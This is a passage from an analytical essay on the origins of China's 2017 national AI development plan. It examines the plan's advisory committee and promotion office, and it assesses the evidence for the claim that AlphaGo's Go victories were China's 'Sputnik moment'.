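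The coordination clauses are also vague, which is consistent with a compromise. The drafters promised to "clarify responsible work units" later, whereas the State Council's plan for emerging industries had named the responsible units from the start. Leaving the division of labour open made it easier for everyone to agree.

The claim about soothing passages is harder to check because Creemers did not identify any. The drafters seem to have meant the section on sharing AI technology between civilian and military users to have practical effect, not only to serve as a concession to the armed forces. New America reports that three military organisations later had seats on the office that carries out the plan.

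Any lead in AI policy that the science ministry won in 2017 did not last. In August 2025 the State Council gave the task of coordinating its AI Plus policy to the National Development and Reform Commission.

### The promotion office and Pan's committee

The ministry held a meeting on 15 November 2017 to start work on the plan and the megaproject. At the meeting, Wang Zhigang announced the advisory committee, and the government set up the coordinating office, called the plan's "promotion office". Murphy, who compiled profiles of the committee's members for CSET, dates the office to this meeting, and USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* also connects the two. New America dates the office to September but lists it among the meeting's announcements, so officials may have agreed on it internally in September. Murphy counts 15 ministries and commissions in all,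 while New America counts 15 agencies in addition to the science ministry.

Pan Yunhe, who had led the Academy's study of AI 2.0, headed the committee. Of the other 26 members, 16 were academicians, three were researchers at institutes and two were professors. The remaining five came from industry, one each from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics.

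The order of the names is revealing. After Pan and Chen Chun, who was also at Zhejiang University, Murphy's list continues with these five people:

1. Li Wei of Beihang University
2. Gao Wen of Peking University
3. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University
4. Wu Cheng of Tsinghua University
5. Li Bohu of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation

Apart from Pan, the heads of the research and applications groups in the Academy's study came from these same institutions, in the same order, and are almost certainly the same people. The ministry seems to have taken the leaders of the Academy's study and added specialists, company representatives and some members with military or security backgrounds.

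The committee's membership is evidence of who wrote the plan but not proof, because officials chose the committee after the plan was finished. Pan and the others were also eminent enough to be natural choices. But their eminence would not explain why the names follow the structure of a study that began in 2015, and the match is consistent with the overlap between Pan's five directions and the plan's research agenda. The committee's influence on later policy is much less clear. Besides the November meeting, Murphy found Chinese media reports of only one event that all its members attended, a work conference of the promotion office in February 2019.

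## Whether AlphaGo's victories prompted the plan

Journalists and analysts often trace the 2017 plan to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat two of the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. They call its victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into founding NASA and spending heavily on science education. The direct evidence that AlphaGo had such an effect on the Chinese government comes from one newspaper report, based on the accounts of two unnamed professors. The dates rule out the strongest version of the claim but are consistent with a weaker one.

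### The two matches

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, in Seoul in March 2016 and won four games to one. The last game, on 15 March, took more than five hours. 邰 (2016) reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that the program misplayed a fight in one corner and fell behind, but still won narrowly.

Go is a Chinese invention, and more than 280 million Chinese people watched the match, according to Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018). Ding cites Wuzhen Institute figures showing that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their highest point of the year just after AlphaGo's victory.

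The second match took place in Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai, from 23 to 27 May 2017. Ke Jie, the 19-year-old world number one, lost all three games. Chinese officials watched the first game alongside Eric Schmidt, the head of Google's parent company, according to a Reuters story in Fortune (2017). Most Chinese people could not watch because censors blocked Google's online broadcast, according to Mcdonald (2017) of the Associated Press.

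Mcdonald also found little coverage in Chinese newspapers and on television after the first game. Two days later, another Reuters story in Fortune said the match was widely reported by Chinese outlets and on social media. Both accounts could be true if the censors cared mainly about live coverage, as the orders Quartz described in May 2017 suggest. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that the authorities had forbidden their organisations to broadcast the event live. One had also been asked not to mention Google by name.

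Ding suggests that the government wanted to spare national pride. Quartz instead connects the ban with Beijing's long dispute with Google, which closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after refusing to cooperate with censors. The dispute is the better explanation, since some of the orders were about Google itself and one streaming company received the ban on 19 May, before Ke Jie had lost a game. Either way, a government that wanted to use the defeat to rally the country is very unlikely to have stopped people from watching it.

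### How the "Sputnik moment" spread

The claim goes back to a report by Paul Mozur in the New York Times in July 2017, when the plan came out. Mozur had spoken to two professors who had advised the government on AI. They were in a position to see how officials reacted, and they agreed with each other, so their testimony deserves some weight. But readers cannot tell who they were or how closely they were involved in the decision.

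Other writers soon made the claim sound firmer. Quartz's summary, written within days, said cautiously that the Go defeats "played a role" in the State Council's ambitions. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017), citing the Times, said the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment. In August, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) reported that the games had "galvanized" politicians and that the two professors had helped shape the plan. By March 2018, Ding was writing that AlphaGo had prompted officials to reconsider their AI strategy immediately. Neither Quartz nor Ding identifies an official who changed course or a decision that followed.

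Kai-Fu Lee told the best-known version of the story. His account opens with Ke Jie slumped at the board in Wuzhen, and he writes that AlphaGo's victories "turned into" China's Sputnik moment. He is describing the people around his office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. He dates the "artificial intelligence fever" to AlphaGo's earlier match against Lee Sedol, and concedes that the fever "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik.

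Kai-Fu Lee says only that the government issued the plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. Readers can easily take this for cause and effect, but he offers no evidence that the match influenced officials. His chronology is also loose. He presents China's 48 per cent share of the world's AI venture funding in 2017 as investors' response to the plan, although the State Council released the plan more than halfway through that year.

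In June 2018, *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons* (Johnson, 2018) called AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie China's Sputnik moment, before Kai-Fu Lee's book made the same comparison. A Council on Foreign Relations blog post applied the label to the 2016 match instead. Newsweek (2019) repeated Lee's story with the emphasis on Ke Jie and left out the comparison's limits. The accounts disagree about who had the Sputnik moment as well as when.

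| Account | Match | Who reacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quartz | Both | The State Council |
| The Verge | Both | Politicians |
| Ding | Lee Sedol | Government officials |
| Johnson | Ke Jie | China as a whole |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Both | Beijing's technology community |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Lee Sedol | China as a whole |
| Newsweek | Ke Jie | Kai-Fu Lee's colleagues in technology |

The leadership ordered the plan after the first AlphaGo match and before the second, which came more than a year later, so it matters which match a writer means. Writers also use "Sputnik moment" for three different claims: that AlphaGo started Chinese AI policy, that it made AI a national priority, and that it sped up work already under way.

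### AI policy before March 2016

Chinese AI policy began before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. The State Council gave AI its own heading in the Internet Plus opinions of July 2015, eight months before the match, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering approved its AI 2.0 study that December.

A newspaper article written during the match supports this chronology. On 9 March 2016, the day of AlphaGo's first win, reporters from *Science and Technology Daily* asked delegates at the annual political meetings in Beijing about it. *围棋人机大战：且看两会上大咖怎么说* (2016), published the next morning, reports Pan Yunhe's reply that the result showed AI had become stronger and that the Academy was already launching an "AI 2.0 plan" to seize the technological high ground of the era. Unlike Wu Fei's 2019 account, Pan's remark was not made in hindsight. It shows that the project had its name and purpose before anyone could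 have designed it as a response to AlphaGo.

According to the same article, the draft national five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, which delegates were then considering, included proposals to promote the commercial use of AI and make it a new source of economic growth. The drafters cannot have written that overnight, so AI already had a place in the country's main economic plan when the match began.

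### Between the match and the leadership's decision

The claim that AlphaGo made AI a national priority is harder to dismiss. The academicians submitted their proposal about two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, and the leadership accepted it about four months after. If the match changed the leadership's thinking, it did so in this period.

The match certainly caused excitement. Yi Jianqiang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told *Science and Technology Daily* that it might act as a "detonator" for AI development. Ding cites an April 2016 workshop on what the match meant for military command and decision-making, which drew strategists from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission. The 2017 plan includes AI support for "command and decision-making" and war-gaming, subjects that the economic planners had left out in 2016. AlphaGo may therefore have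 had some influence on the plan's military section, but the Chinese military was already investing more in AI because of the "Third Offset", a 2014 Pentagon strategy for keeping ahead of rivals through new technology.

The Chinese text of the plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, does not mention AlphaGo, DeepMind or Go. The only trace of AlphaGo is deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. This method was central to AlphaGo, and the drafters list it sixth among nine topics for research on machine learning. If the government had been reacting mainly to AlphaGo, it would probably have given the method more prominence.

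Vice-minister Li Meng did not mention AlphaGo at the press briefing of 21 July 2017 either, according to the State Council Information Office's transcript. Li came closest when saying that AI could already surpass the human brain at game-playing, recognition, control and prediction in a growing number of specialised fields. Pan's paper of December 2016 has almost the same list, but with "translation" instead of game-playing. Li's word for game-playing, 博弈, also covers strategic contests in general. Li may have been thinking of Go, but went on to give face recognition as the example.

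Pan wrote in that paper that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol "attracted a new wave of global attention", and used the program to illustrate how a machine can turn large amounts of data into knowledge. But Pan did not use the match to argue for a Chinese programme.

This omission is only weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence. The Chinese government seldom says in its plans that a foreign company prompted it to act, and naming Google would have been especially awkward two months after censors had told journalists to avoid mentioning it. The leadership could have been impressed by the match and still have preferred Li's account, in which Chinese academicians made a proposal and the leadership promptly accepted it.

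AlphaGo probably helped the proposal by making AI familiar and urgent to people who had not followed it. The two professors' testimony, the timing and the public excitement are consistent with this, but they do not show that the leadership would have refused the proposal without AlphaGo. The Academy had commissioned a study of national strategy, which was always likely to end in a request for a national programme. South Korea's response was much closer to the American reaction to Sputnik. Its government promised 1 trillion won for AI research within days of Lee Sedol's defeat.

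### Did AlphaGo speed things up?

The Academy's team held its launch meeting in the spring of 2016, a week after the match. The match can hardly explain that date, since the organisers had already set up the study's seven groups by then. The team sent its proposal to the government about eight weeks after the launch, which is fast for a major study. Excitement over AlphaGo may partly explain the speed, though Wu attributes it to leaders' advice that the project should produce results early.

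The drafting does not look rushed. It took a year, and the science ministry missed its own forecast that the plan would be published soon after parliament's March 2017 session.

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have prompted the plan. The leadership had ordered it ten months earlier, and the science minister had publicly promised it more than two months before the first game in Wuzhen. The State Council completed the text six weeks after the last game. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* asks whether the plan's appearance two months after the match was a coincidence. It was, as far as the decision to have a plan is concerned. The match could have hurried the final approvals, but there is no evidence that it did.

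### Existing efforts and the American example

Ding instead sees the plan as formalising work that Chinese agencies, cities and companies had already begun. A month before its release, for example, the city of Tianjin announced a US$5 billion fund for the AI industry. New America also notes that China's large technology companies had put a lot of time and money into AI well before the government set targets. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists the plan in a table of national initiatives from 2015 to 2019, between earlier industrial plans and later plans for carrying out policy.

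This continuity does not explain why the leadership wanted a separate national plan in the summer of 2016, when the economic planners had issued one for AI only two months earlier. Ding also gives AlphaGo some weight, calling Lee Sedol's defeat "one turning point" in China's view of AI. The two explanations are compatible if the match drew attention to existing work.

Ding also argues that Chinese officials followed American strategy closely. In October 2016 the Obama administration released the first of three reports on AI, and Baidu searches for the subject rose sharply again. Other analysts took similarities between these reports and the 2017 plan as a sign that the drafters knew the American documents well. A 2017 book by researchers from Tencent and an institute under the industry ministry described China as following the United States and Canada in issuing a national AI strategy. Ding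 cautions against "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that another government reads events as one's own would.

Official evidence links the plan to foreign AI strategies, but not to AlphaGo. The plan's opening section says, in DigiChina's translation, that the major developed countries are treating AI as "a major strategy" and issuing more plans for it. Li Meng confirmed that officials had studied such plans while writing their own.

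The American reports cannot have prompted the decision to have a plan, because the leadership had made that decision three months before the first report appeared. They could have affected the plan's contents, most likely the passages about jobs, ethics and safety, which the White House discussed at length and the Internet Plus AI plan had barely touched. They had much less influence on the research agenda, since the Academy's groups had organised their work around its five directions by March 2016.

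### What the comparison does

If the evidence is this thin, the popularity of the Sputnik story needs explaining. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) examined Chinese policy documents and news reports, did fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, and found that international investors and a development-focused state talk about AI in increasingly similar terms, while the politics of AI is much less uniform in practice. Kai-Fu Lee's book is a good example of that shared language. Lee, a technology investor, describes investors, entrepreneurs and officials as all turning to AI together, which leaves little room for the rivalries between ministries that shaped the plan.

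Western writers often use the comparison to make a point about security. Johnson's article is about an arms race, and according to the post for the Council on Foreign Relations, China learned from AlphaGo that AI would decide future economic and military superiority. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the wider literature that compares US-China relations in AI to the Cold War. It found that the framing comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

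The South China Morning Post notes that, after the plan came out, people turned the comparison around and began calling the plan a Sputnik moment for Washington. Commentators used the phrase again in early 2025 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and China Daily treated the label warily. In July 2026 *Beyond Sputnik*, a commentary on a Gansu provincial government website, rejected the label altogether, calling it a Cold War idea that misrepresents how China develops technology.
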